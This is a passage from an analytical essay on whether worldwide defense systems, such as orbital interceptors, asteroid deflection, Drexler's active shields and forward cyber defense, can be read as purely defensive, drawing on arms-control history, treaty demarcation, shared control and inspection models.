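A system can have one of these without the others. The campaign that wiped out smallpox in the 1970s reached across Africa and Asia, where health workers traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people nearby. But the vaccine worked against one disease, and nobody who ran the campaign could have turned it against a government. Reach still carries some risk, because people who enter a country to protect it can do other things there. In 2011 the CIA used a hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan as cover while it tried to confirm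 that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad.

The interceptors around Moscow, by contrast, can hit only things that come down near the city. The Russian government alone decides what they fire at, but that freedom takes little from other states beyond the ability to hit Moscow. The controller's freedom matters more when a system can reach farther and hit more kinds of threats.

### Interceptors in orbit

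The best time to stop a missile is the boost phase, when it is easy to see and has not yet released warheads or decoys. In *The Golden Dome Proposal*, Lamb (2026) puts this phase at about three minutes for an intercontinental missile, which then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. An interceptor on land or at sea can reach the missile in time only if it is launched within several hundred kilometres of the launch site, and nobody could station one that close to silos deep inside Russia or China. Interceptors on satellites avoid this problem because states accept that other states' satellites fly over them.

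A satellite in low orbit can't stay above one country. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, it must move at about 7.6 kilometres a second to stay up, so it circles the Earth in about an hour and a half while the planet turns beneath it. It crosses a circle 1,000 kilometres wide in a little over two minutes. The only satellites that appear stationary from the ground are about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and an interceptor that left from there at 4 kilometres a second would need more than two hours to arrive.

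An interceptor that can travel 500 kilometres in the time available covers a circle of about 785,000 square kilometres, or roughly 1/650 of the Earth's surface. If a state spreads 650 of these interceptors evenly around the world, on average one will be within reach of a given launch site, and the other 649 will be over oceans and other countries. About one will also be within reach of every other launch site, so a constellation that guards against one site guards against nearly all of them.

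Published estimates of constellation size follow the same logic. The Congressional Budget Office's May 2026 design uses 7,800 satellites against ten missiles, or 780 per missile. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the satellites would fly in near-polar orbits and that the United States would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year, or about four a day. For North Korea alone, estimates run from the Congressional Budget Office's 1,000 to 2,000 interceptors against one or two liquid-fuelled missiles to the American Physical Society's 40,000 against ten solid-fuelled ones, which burn out sooner, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists report *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment*.

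A state can narrow the coverage a little by choosing orbits that don't go far north or south. North Korea lies below about 43 degrees north, so interceptors meant only for its missiles could stay between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, a band that still contains 71 percent of the Earth's surface. Most of Russia's silos are farther north and would be out of reach, but China's three new silo fields lie between about 40 and 43 degrees north, the same latitudes as North Korea. Lair and colleagues note that a constellation sized for the most crowded launch area covers other areas about as well, even if its owner doesn't need that coverage.

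A defense against North Korean missiles does not need worldwide reach. In 2017 the physicists Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol proposed stopping these missiles with interceptors on drones that would circle off the country's coast. The interceptors could not have reached silos in western China. A state that puts interceptors in orbit for the same task gets worldwide reach, and other states can see that it had an alternative.

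Decision time also affects how many satellites the shield needs, because an interceptor doesn't move until the launch is detected and the decision to fire is made. Lair and colleagues consider delays of 45, 30 and 15 seconds. The table uses their burn times and assumes an interceptor travels at a steady 4 kilometres a second.

| Missile | Burn time | Interceptors in orbit for each one within reach, deciding in 45 seconds | Deciding in 15 seconds |
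|---|---|---|---|
| Russian SS-18, liquid fuel | 245 seconds | 250 | 190 |
| Russian Topol, solid fuel | 186 seconds | 510 | 350 |
| Imagined fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 3,350 | 1,400 |

These figures are rough, since real interceptors take time to speed up, but they show why a designer would want to remove people from the decision. Deciding in 15 seconds instead of 45 shrinks the constellation by about a third against the Topol and by more than half against a fast-burning missile. Lair and colleagues say that a 15-second delay would leave no real time for anyone to decide, and that the shield might attack peaceful space launches or scientific rockets. In 1995 Russian radar operators briefly took a Norwegian rocket, launched to study the northern lights, for a possible American missile, but they had several minutes to find out that it was harmless.

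Hitting a missile while its engine is still burning can also hurt bystanders. Lair and colleagues point out that the warhead may survive and fall short of its target, possibly in a populated area. The shortest route from North Korea to the eastern United States crosses northeastern China, Siberia and Canada, so people there could be under the path of such a warhead.

Interceptors in orbit would probably work better against satellites than against missiles. Anyone can calculate a satellite's path days ahead, and an attacker can wait for a convenient moment. In 2008 the US Navy used an SM-3 interceptor with modified software to destroy a failed American spy satellite. A constellation of 7,800 interceptors would outnumber the satellites that Russia and China had in orbit in 2025 several times over. An interceptor that can add 4 kilometres a second to its speed could also reach the satellites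 36,000 kilometres up, including some that warn of missile attack, if its batteries and guidance lasted the roughly five-hour trip.

Space-based interceptors could also stop a rival from launching anything. A rocket that carries a satellite burns for eight minutes or more, much longer than a missile. By the same rough arithmetic, about 160 of the 7,800 interceptors would be within reach of such a launch, compared with about 15 for a Topol missile. So the first state to finish a constellation could prevent others from building one. The engineer K. Eric Drexler pointed out this danger in *Engines of Creation* (Drexler 1986), during the debate over Reagan's shield, and said that such defenses "smell of offense".

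The interceptors would burn up in the lower atmosphere, so they couldn't attack cities, tanks or low-flying cruise missiles. If they can travel 500 kilometres, only about a dozen of the 7,800 would be near any one launch site, and a rival could try to destroy those just before launching its missiles. No such constellation exists yet, but the Space Force expects to start connecting interceptors to the rest of Golden Dome in 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

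A finished satellite constellation could act against anything that rises into space from anywhere on Earth or travels through it. Its controller could change the list of targets with a command from the ground, and the satellites would look the same to everyone else before and after.

### Diverting asteroids

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Nature* that a defense against asteroids could be dangerous, even though asteroids belong to no country and a large one endangers them all. Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth can also push a harmless one onto it. Sagan and Ostro supported searching for asteroids but opposed building the means to divert them before anyone had found a real threat.

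The argument depends partly on how rare large impacts are. An asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth perhaps once every 500,000 years. If building a deflection system created even a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of someone misusing it to cause such an impact, the system would add five times as much danger as it could remove.

The usefulness of asteroid deflection as a weapon also depends on how many harmless asteroids pass nearby. The radius of the Moon's orbit is about 60 times that of the Earth, so a circle as wide as the orbit has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. For every asteroid that hits the Earth, a few thousand of the same size therefore pass closer than the Moon. Asteroids that a state could divert toward the Earth as a weapon would come along far more often than ones it had to deflect to save the world.

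One reply is that making an asteroid hit is much harder than making it miss. Changing an asteroid's speed along its orbit by 1 centimetre a second moves it about 9,500 kilometres off course after ten years, because the effect builds up. Turning a direct hit into a near miss means moving the asteroid by the Earth's radius, which takes a change of about 0.7 centimetres a second. Making an asteroid hit the Earth when it would otherwise pass at the Moon's distance takes about 40. NASA's DART spacecraft, which deliberately struck an asteroid about 150 metres across in September 2022, changed its speed by about 0.27 centimetres a second. With ten years' notice, a defender would need about three such spacecraft against an asteroid of that size, and an attacker would need about 150.

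The attacker would also need far better aim than a defender. Debris flying off the asteroid made the momentum DART transferred more than three times the spacecraft's own, and engineers could not have predicted that figure closely. The extra push would help a defender, but an attacker who had to move an asteroid 384,000 kilometres and was off by 10 percent would miss the Earth by several times the planet's width. Hitting a particular country would take repeated corrections.

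Another reply is that a diversion would take years, during which astronomers everywhere could measure the asteroid's new orbit, work out where it was going and see which spacecraft had visited it. The victim could retaliate long before the impact. States with nuclear weapons also already have a faster and more accurate way to destroy a country.

These replies work well against the fear that a government would choose asteroids as weapons, but less well if the attacker doesn't care about surviving, which was part of what worried Sagan and Ostro. Warning time also helps only if someone else could push the asteroid back. If only one state had spacecraft able to do this, the others would have years of warning but no way to stop the asteroid.

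Even an honest attempt to deflect an asteroid can shift danger from one country to another. Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, described this problem in the 2000s. Slowing or speeding up an asteroid moves its point of impact along a line across the Earth until the asteroid misses the planet. If the spacecraft fails halfway, the asteroid hits somewhere else on the line. In early 2025 astronomers briefly gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 a chance of about 3 percent of hitting the Earth in 2032. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. Later observations ruled out an impact, but if they had shown the asteroid heading for India, a mission that moved the impact point westwards and then failed could have left it in Nigeria.

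An asteroid defense has worldwide reach but handles only one kind of threat, and whoever controls it has little freedom because its missions are slow and visible. Other governments would have years to object to a mission they distrusted, compared with seconds for an interceptor in orbit.

### Drexler's active shields

Drexler himself proposed a shield that would have great reach but give its controller almost no freedom. His main concern was assemblers, machines about the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. They did not exist in 1986 and still don't. If one escaped or someone released it on purpose, it might multiply like bacteria, using the living world as raw material.

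An attack by self-copying machines would leave little time to respond. If a machine copies itself every fifteen minutes, one machine becomes 16 after an hour, about 17 million after six hours and about 280 trillion after twelve. Drexler concluded that the defense had to be in place beforehand, as the immune system is. He argued that defenders would have the advantage of fighting on home ground, with prepared positions and stockpiled resources, and he pointed out that bodies have held off viruses and bacteria for a billion years, though with many failures.

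He called these defenses active shields, meaning any automated system "designed to protect without threatening". His example was a shield in space that could detect the launch of a thousand missiles, identify it as an apparent first strike, and try to destroy them. If the shield fired only at massive flights of missiles, nobody could use it to attack a satellite or blockade space. Its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would command it from day to day. It would then give some protection to the countries on both sides, as a sea or a mountain range does.

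Fetter and others found that missile shields work best against the disorganized retaliation of a state that has already lost most of its missiles. A shield that acts only against large launches would partly solve this problem. If it acted only when more than 200 missiles took off together, it would respond to a first strike of 1,000 missiles but not to the victim's retaliation with its 40 surviving missiles, so both sides would keep their ability to retaliate. An attacker might get around the rule by launching 150 missiles at a time, but the victim could then fire back between waves.

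Drexler suggested letting several countries inspect the shield's designs, its components and some steps of its production, to show them what it would and wouldn't do. He thought the builders could allow this without revealing how to make everything. Alternatively, rivals could build the shield together.

The idea is harder to apply to the self-copying machines that Drexler feared most. A thousand missiles taking off at once cannot be mistaken for anything else, but a dangerous assembler might look much like one that makes medicines. Drexler argued that arms control could not work for this technology because a breakthrough might happen in any laboratory or in a hacker's basement. A shield would have the same difficulty unless it could monitor such places. He also advised the democracies not to threaten any government's control over its own territory, and it is hard to see how a shield could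 do that monitoring without posing such a threat.

Drexler's ideas still have followers, including the Foresight Institute. Its *Defend Against Physical Threats* argues that monitoring for nuclear weapons is fairly tolerable because ordinary people have no private reason to trade uranium. Monitoring for misuse of biology or molecular machines would mean watching, at the scale of molecules, what small laboratories do with general-purpose tools. The institute says people should be appalled by such surveillance, and proposes many shields that watch each other instead of a single shield.

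Drexler also assumed that one group of states would take the lead. He expected it to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time and use it to keep any opponent from catching up. The shield would then face only what people could gather in secret inside the territory it protected, much as a police force does. He hoped that automated engineering would let the leader do the equivalent of a million years of design work in a single year. Under this plan, rivals would inspect a shield whose builder could already defeat them. Drexler saw that this made it doubly hard for the leader to look unthreatening, and he wanted it to set up open institutions whose goals would be very difficult to change.

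The physicist Mark Gubrud doubted that any state would get so far ahead. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud 1997), he expected several states to master molecular manufacturing at about the same time and to fear falling behind. If weapons factories can copy themselves, each copying cycle a state loses halves its forces relative to its rival's. With a fifteen-minute cycle, a state that started an hour late would be outnumbered 16 to 1 until the raw materials ran out.

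Gubrud's description of protective measures is much less reassuring than Drexler's. A state with this technology could dig deep shelters for its whole population, perhaps in days during a crisis, and build interceptors in almost any number. This would alarm rivals in the same way as a missile shield over cities. He suggested that Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, might feel free to build such shelters at any time, and that nuclear states might then be unable to resist following its example.

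He also expected states to send insect-sized devices into each other's territory to spy or to disable weapons, which would create "an ambiguous zone between war and peace". This matters for active shields because a device that crosses a border to look for dangerous replicators would be very similar to one that crosses it to prepare an attack. A country that found one in a missile silo would have to guess its purpose, and Gubrud wrote that finding such devices could be the country's last warning before it lost its weapons.

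Sensors that only watch can also do this kind of damage. Gubrud thought that swarms of tiny sensors would make it impossible to hide a missile submarine in the ocean. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* describes a nearer-term version, in which unmanned vessels, aircraft and underwater sensors search the seas together, but adds that handling so much data and striking every submarine at once would be difficult. A government could build such a network to protect its own coast, but if it worked, it would also expose the submarines that Jervis considered the best guarantee of a safe nuclear world.

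All of this remains speculative. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built an assembler, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that roam freely and copy themselves. Doing without such machines makes an accident less likely, but someone might still build one deliberately. An active shield against such machines would have more reach than anything in orbit and could handle a wider range of threats. Its controller's freedom would depend on whether outsiders could check and limit the rules the shield followed, which nobody has tried on this scale.

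### Defenders inside rival networks

States already do something like what Gubrud described, but they send software across borders instead of insect-sized machines. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, argued that a state that wants to protect its own networks has good reasons to break into other states' networks. Once inside, it can learn which tools the other side's hackers use and which targets they have chosen, and it can block an attack before it begins.

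According to Dutch press reports from 2018, Dutch intelligence officers got into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched people come and go through a security camera. They were then able to warn the United States that the group was attacking the State Department.

Buchanan argued that a state can't easily tell why an intruder is in its networks. Access lets an intruder read files and often, with some further work, delete them or shut down machines. States planning attacks also have to get in early, because it can take months to learn how a rival's power grid works. A government that finds foreign code in an important network may therefore be looking at defensive monitoring, ordinary spying or the first stage of an attack. It has reason to assume the worst and break into the other side's networks in return.

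Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists breaking into rival networks among the ways governments defend themselves, along with operations that disrupt attacks in progress. In 2018 the US Defense Department made this official policy under the name "defend forward", and said it would "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", which is usually a computer in another country.

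An intruder's choice of target sometimes reveals its purpose. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had been inside some water, power and transport networks for at least five years. The agencies inferred that the hackers were preparing for sabotage, because a water utility holds few secrets worth stealing. China denied involvement. An intruder that stays within the computers of a rival's hackers, as the Dutch did, can much more plausibly claim to be defending itself. But an intruder in a defense ministry could be stealing secrets, preparing for sabotage or defending itself, and governments have the most to fear from intrusions there.

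Cyber intrusions have also caused less escalation than the dilemma might suggest. Lohn reports a common view that their effects have mostly been small and reversible, and that intrusions played a limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Governments have long spied on each other and rarely go to war over it. Buchanan's argument is more worrying in a crisis, when a government that finds an intruder in its military networks may not have time to learn what the intruder can do.

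AI affects both sides of cyber conflict because attackers and defenders can use the same search to find flaws. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, and asked how AI might affect each. The attacker needs only one way in and chooses when to strike, while the defender designs the network, can watch everything that happens on it and can recover afterwards. Lohn found no single answer for cyber conflict as a whole, and called the judgments on individual arguments preliminary.

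In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a competition in which AI systems searched widely used software for flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that the organisers had not planted. An attacker could use the same process to find flaws without repairing them.

In the earlier example of software with 100 flaws, attacker and defender searched independently, and if each found half, the attacker had about 25 usable flaws left. If both use the same AI, they may find the same 50 flaws, and the attacker has none left once the defender has repaired them. So AI that everyone can use might favour the defender, as long as the repairs come in time. But organisations are slow to install repairs. If 1,000 organisations use the software and a tenth of those still exposed install the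 fix each day, about 350 are still exposed after ten days. By then, attackers have learned from the published fix where the flaw was.

A state whose AI was better than everyone else's would find flaws that no one else knew about in software its rivals also used, and would have to decide whether to tell the maker. Telling the maker would protect everyone, including rivals, but the state would lose a way into its rivals' networks. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept quiet for about five years about a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying. In 2017 an unknown group published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and that May attackers used it in WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

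A controller could also send the repairs out itself. In 2003 someone released a worm that broke into computers, removed another worm called Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's fix, but it spread so aggressively that it clogged many networks. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' code from hundreds of computers in the United States without asking the owners first. An AI system that did the same in every country would defend computers worldwide. It could act against any threat that runs as software on any connected computer, but the same access would let its controller copy or delete the data there. No court has authority over computers in every country, so none could approve the whole operation as one did for the FBI.

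## Whether a worldwide shield can be read as purely defensive

Suppose a state built a shield that could act against threats anywhere, and meant to use it only against attackers. Other states could read it as purely defensive only if its controller could not use it against a country that was attacking nobody. They might still tolerate a shield that failed this test, since states already live with many things that could hurt them.

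The argument that outsiders could never read it as purely defensive has four premises:

1. The shield must be able to act inside or above a rival's territory.
2. What it can destroy includes the rival's own defenses and means of retaliation.
3. Its controller decides what counts as a threat and may change its mind.
4. Rivals can't know the controller's future intentions, so they must judge the shield by what it could do.

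If all four premises are true, a rival has to plan for the controller using the shield against it, even if the controller has been peaceful so far. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

### Meeting threats outside anyone's territory

Some threats can be stopped without operating over a rival's country. Engineers would try to deflect an asteroid millions of kilometres from the Earth. A long-range missile spends most of its flight in space, and an interceptor from Alaska would hit it there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of space.

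The objection is correct, but a rival can lose something important without anyone crossing its border.

| Threat | Where a shield could meet it | What a rival could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Deep space | Nothing, unless the controller misdirects one |
| Missile in mid-flight | Space, often above oceans or the Arctic | Its ability to retaliate |
| Missile just after launch | Above the country that fired it | Its ability to retaliate and to launch satellites |
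| Engineered virus | The laboratory, or wherever it spreads | Control over its own laboratories |
| Computer attack | The victim's network or the attacker's | Its secrets, and perhaps the use of its networks |

A state that relies on retaliation loses as much when an interceptor stops its warhead over the Pacific as when one stops it over its silos. The argument against a missile shield therefore doesn't depend on whether the shield operates inside another state's territory, but the argument against a shield that hunts for viruses or hackers does.

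The world could also be protected without a single worldwide shield if every country vaccinated its own people and repaired its own software. Nobody would have to act abroad, but each country would have to succeed separately. If 190 countries each have a 95 percent chance of keeping out a virus, it will probably get into nine or ten of them and can spread again from there. Stopping the virus in the laboratory where it began would protect every country, but only a controller with access to every laboratory could guarantee that.

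Governments have long justified supervising other countries by the need to stop trouble at its source. Jervis quotes a historian's summary of how the Austrian statesman Metternich defended overseeing the Italian states in the 1820s. Metternich reasoned that a bad decision inside one state could disturb its neighbours and so amounted to interference in their affairs. He concluded that great powers had a duty to supervise smaller governments "in the name of the sacred right of independence of every state", though a smaller state such as Naples could not supervise Vienna on the same grounds.

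### The line that negotiators drew in 1997

A shield that could in principle stop a rival's retaliation may be unable to do so in practice because its interceptors are too few, too slow or too far away. American and Russian negotiators spent nearly four years in the 1990s trying to set such limits in writing.

The ABM Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles, which it called strategic. It did not limit theater missile defenses, which are meant to stop shorter-range missiles, but it forbade giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define "strategic missile" or "in an ABM mode". This began to matter when the United States became more interested in advanced theater defenses after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia.

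The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) reports that the United States proposed applying the treaty to an interceptor only if, in a test, it had destroyed a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres a second. A Chinese missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres reaches about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometres a second.

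The Russians wanted the treaty to cover interceptors based on their ability, even if nobody had tested them against a strategic missile. It would apply to any interceptor that could hit a target moving at 3 kilometres a second or that itself flew faster than that. They also wanted to limit the number and location of theater defenses. The United States refused, partly because its navy was considering interceptors that would fly at more than 4 kilometres a second.

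On September 26, 1997, the two countries signed a compromise, along with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km a second | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets allowed in tests** | Up to 5 km a second and 3,500 km in range | The same |
| **If the tests stay within those limits** | The system is free of the treaty's limits | Each state judges for itself whether its system complies |
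| **Basing in space** | The agreements count all space-based interceptors as fast | Banned |

The signatories also promised not to deploy theater defenses that would pose a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces. This standard was looser than the ABM Treaty's, as some American arms controllers complained, because the treaty forbade giving even one theater interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile.

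The line had a technical weakness, because an interceptor doesn't stop working when its target passes 5 kilometres a second. Suppose an interceptor flying at 3 kilometres a second starts 400 kilometres from a missile coming straight at it. They meet after 50 seconds if the missile travels at 5 kilometres a second, and after 40 if it travels at 7. Against the faster missile, the defender has a fifth less time and can protect a smaller area, but the interceptor may still hit some strategic missiles.

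Limits on tests also did not restrict untested abilities, which was why Russia had objected to the American rule from the beginning. The American position was reasonable to the interceptor's owner, since few generals would rely on an interceptor to protect a city if it had never been tested against the real threat. But a Russian planner had to consider the chance that it would work anyway.

The line also assumed that the countries theater defenses were meant to stop would have only short-range missiles. In August 1998, eleven months after the signing, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. By 2017 it was testing intercontinental missiles, so a defense against it had to be able to stop the kind of missile Russia would use to retaliate.

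American politics ended the agreements. Many Republicans in Congress thought the ABM Treaty was obsolete and feared that the administration would weaken its own interceptors to avoid arguments with Moscow. President Clinton promised to send the agreements to the Senate once the Russian parliament had approved START II, the treaty on missiles with several warheads. The Russian parliament did so in April 2000, on condition that the United States ratify the 1997 agreements. Clinton never submitted them (Congressional Research Service, 2002), and they lost their purpose when the United States left the ABM Treaty, which they were meant to clarify.

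The navy's faster interceptor became the SM-3, and the line drawn in 1997 would have forbidden its 2020 test against a target resembling an intercontinental missile. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) notes that Congress had required the test, partly because of North Korea's new missiles, and that the target probably carried no decoys or other countermeasures.

Limits that are easier to check have lasted longer. The ABM Treaty's cap of 100 interceptors held for three decades because satellites can count silos much more easily than they can measure what an interceptor could do.

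A worldwide shield would probably include interceptors in orbit. American officials said that nobody could tell a space-based theater interceptor from a strategic one, and the two governments therefore banned them all. Long-range missiles spend more time above the atmosphere than short-range ones, so an interceptor in orbit that can hit a short-range missile can hit a long-range one more easily.

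### Sharing the technology and sharing control

If the danger lies in one government deciding what counts as a threat, several governments could decide together. The best-known offer to share a missile defense came from Ronald Reagan. In a debate with Walter Mondale in October 1984, he suggested that once the United States had a working system, it could demonstrate it to the Soviet Union and even give it away. Mondale objected to sharing the country's most advanced technology with its main enemy.

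Reagan repeated his offer to share the shield with Mikhail Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously, since the Americans would not even share equipment for oil wells or dairies. The offer probably was sincere, but Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt it. A working shield was many years away, so a different president would have to keep the promise. Soviet cities would also have depended for protection on a design whose weaknesses the Americans knew.

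Even if the United States had kept its promise to give the Soviet Union a copy of the shield, each side would have controlled only its own. Two equal shields that let some missiles through can still give an advantage to whichever side strikes first.

Sharing information is easier, and the United States and Russia tried it several times. In 1992 George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin began talks on a joint system to protect many countries against limited missile attacks. The Clinton administration ended the talks when it turned to the question of where to draw the line between theater and strategic defenses. In March 1997 Clinton and Yeltsin said there was "considerable scope for cooperation" in theater defense, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997). In 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a center in Moscow where American and Russian officers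 would share warnings of missile launches. The governments argued about taxes and legal liability, and the center never opened.

Joint warning would be useful even between rivals, because two governments that see the same data are less likely to mistake a scientific rocket for an attack. But sharing data doesn't settle who fires the interceptors. In 2010 the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, proposed that Russia and NATO divide Europe into sectors, with each side shooting down missiles that crossed its own. NATO would not make a non-member responsible for protecting its members, so it offered two separate systems that exchanged data, which left Russia with no say over NATO's interceptors.

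Real shared control means that somebody can say no. Suppose five governments run a shield together, and each has a 95 percent chance of agreeing in time that an attack from outside the group is real. If they decide independently, the rules for using the shield give these results:

| Who must agree | Chance that the shield acts in time | Which members it could be used against |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Nearly 100% | Any of the others |
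| Any three | 99.9% | The outvoted two |
| All five | 77% | None |

Only the rule that all five must agree makes the shield harmless to each of them. That rule also makes the shield useless to any of the five that another attacks, since the attacker would refuse its consent. The remaining 188 members of the United Nations would still face a shield controlled by others.

The question of vetoes arose in 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to place all dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. No state would be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union expected the United States and its friends to outvote it, so it insisted on keeping its veto. It also objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

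A veto over each shot is also too slow for some threats. An interceptor in orbit may have less than a minute to begin its attack, which leaves no time for five governments to consult. They would have to agree on the rules beforehand and let the system apply them. Control would then lie with whoever could rewrite those rules, or seize the ground stations and send commands without the others.

A shared shield would be hard for one partner to take over if each partner supplied something the others couldn't do without. The International Space Station relied for years on Russian engines to keep it in orbit and on American solar panels for most of its power, and the partnership survived the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But any partner in such a shield could disable it, perhaps just before an attack.

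The Foresight Institute proposes something closer to a balance of power. Each part of the shield would have a different owner and would monitor the other parts. If one part misbehaved, the rest would combine to stop it. Whether this works depends on how the shield is divided. If three owners each hold a third, any two can stop the other. If one holds 60 percent, the others may be too weak to stop it, even together.

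The institute admits that it has "no simple answer" to the danger that one side might deploy its part before the others, or that fear of this might lead someone to strike first. It adds that the leading military powers would have to give up much of their advantage, and that any power able to build a shield that restrains its owner could also build one without that restraint.

Shared control therefore weakens the premise that one controller can change its mind, but only for the states that share control. It also works best between governments that already trust each other enough to build a system together.

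### Friends, enemies and capabilities

The political scientist Alexander Wendt questioned whether states judge each other by capability. In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), he observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. If he is right, the same shield can look defensive to some states and threatening to others, depending on their relations with its owner. American interceptors in orbit would pass over both Canada and Russia, but Canada has much less reason to worry about them.

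Capability explains part of Wendt's example. Britain draws its submarine missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, so it could not keep its force going for long against American wishes. France is a better test because it builds its own missiles, and Americans do not fear those either, so friendship does seem to matter.

But the greater a state's capability, the more a small loss of trust raises the expected danger from it. Suppose Americans put the chance of a British attack in a given year at one in a million and of a North Korean one at one in a thousand, and assume that each attacker would use everything it has. The expected number of warheads is 0.0005 from Britain and 0.005 from North Korea, so North Korea is ten times as dangerous. If the chance of a British attack rose to one in 50,000, still tiny, the expected number would be 0.01, twice the North Korean figure.

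Countries don't always rely on their allies' friendship. In 1967 General Charles Ailleret, the head of the French armed forces, argued that France's nuclear force should be able to strike in any direction, even though the Soviet Union was the only obvious enemy and France was an American ally. In May 2025 President Trump said that joining Golden Dome would cost Canada $61 billion, or nothing if it became an American state, so a Canadian government could reasonably wonder what its protection would depend on.

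Good will toward a rival is even weaker protection. Ramsay MacDonald, a British prime minister between the wars, told the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". Jervis did not dispute this, but wrote that the trouble came from the consequences of British policy, whatever the British wanted.

Wendt's comparison shows that rivals consider both what a shield could do and how likely its controller is to misuse it. But a controller's apparent intentions reassure least between states that already distrust each other, which are the states most affected by the security dilemma. A worldwide shield reaches those states as well as its owner's friends.

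### What inspectors would learn

A rival that doesn't trust whoever controls the shield might trust inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states seldom accept this solution. Inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or race ahead than to keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

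A simplified version of their model shows how the lower limit arises. Suppose secretly building a banned weapon costs a state 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success in a given year, and success is worth 30. Cheating then brings an expected net gain of 2. Suppose the agreement is worth 5 to the state, which loses it if inspectors catch the cheating or if the weapon succeeds and ends the agreement. To deter cheating, the total chance of losing the agreement must be at least 40 percent. Success accounts for 10 percentage points, so inspectors must catch at least a third of the 90 percent of attempts that haven't yet succeeded.

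The upper limit depends on what else the inspectors see. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the agreement is worth 10 to the inspecting state, so that state will keep the agreement as long as exploiting what it has learned is worth no more than 10.

| Inspection | Chance of catching cheating | Worth of exploiting what inspectors learn, if few secrets are nearby | The same, if many secrets are nearby |
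|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| Visits to declared sites | 25% | 7 | 9 |
| Visits to suspected sites | 40% | 8 | 11 |
| Permanent access everywhere | 90% | 11 | 15 |

Visits to suspected sites satisfy both sides when there are few secrets nearby, but no level of inspection does when there are many. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors could then have complete access without leaving either state militarily worse off than it would be with no agreement.

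Their clearest case is Iraq. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal illegal work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took this as proof that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

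Britain had a similar problem between the wars. Its admirals warned that inspections would show how low their stocks of war material had fallen, and the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. So an honest state can refuse inspections because they would expose its weakness.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a workable level of inspection in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They settled for less access and a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile among those leaving without revealing the design of the others.

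Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows that the cases are important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending inspection problems caused. They also chose the cases, and Saddam's fear of inspectors was unusually personal. Even so, officials in the interwar and Cold War cases described the same trade-off in private records, so it is hard to dismiss as an invention of the model.

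The rival would inspect the owner of a worldwide shield to check limits on it, and could learn from those inspections how to get past the shield. How much it would learn depends on the kind of limit being checked.

- **Number.** The United States openly states how many interceptors it has in Alaska and California. Anyone can work out how many missiles would overwhelm them, but a large rival could estimate this anyway.
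- **Speed and range.** In 1997 the United States agreed to tell Russia the size, fuel type and highest tested speed of its theater interceptors, and the frequency band and power of their radars. So it thought it could reveal this much safely.
- **Rules and recognition.** To check that a shield ignores peaceful launches or a rival's retaliation, inspectors would need to know how it recognises a threat. Someone who knows that can design a missile or a virus that the shield will not recognise.

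The software rules matter most for a shield meant to handle many kinds of threat, and they are also the easiest to change. An inspector who reads the software can't be sure that the controller won't change it later. A limit built into the hardware is more reassuring because changing it requires replacing equipment, such as an interceptor with too little fuel to reach high orbit.

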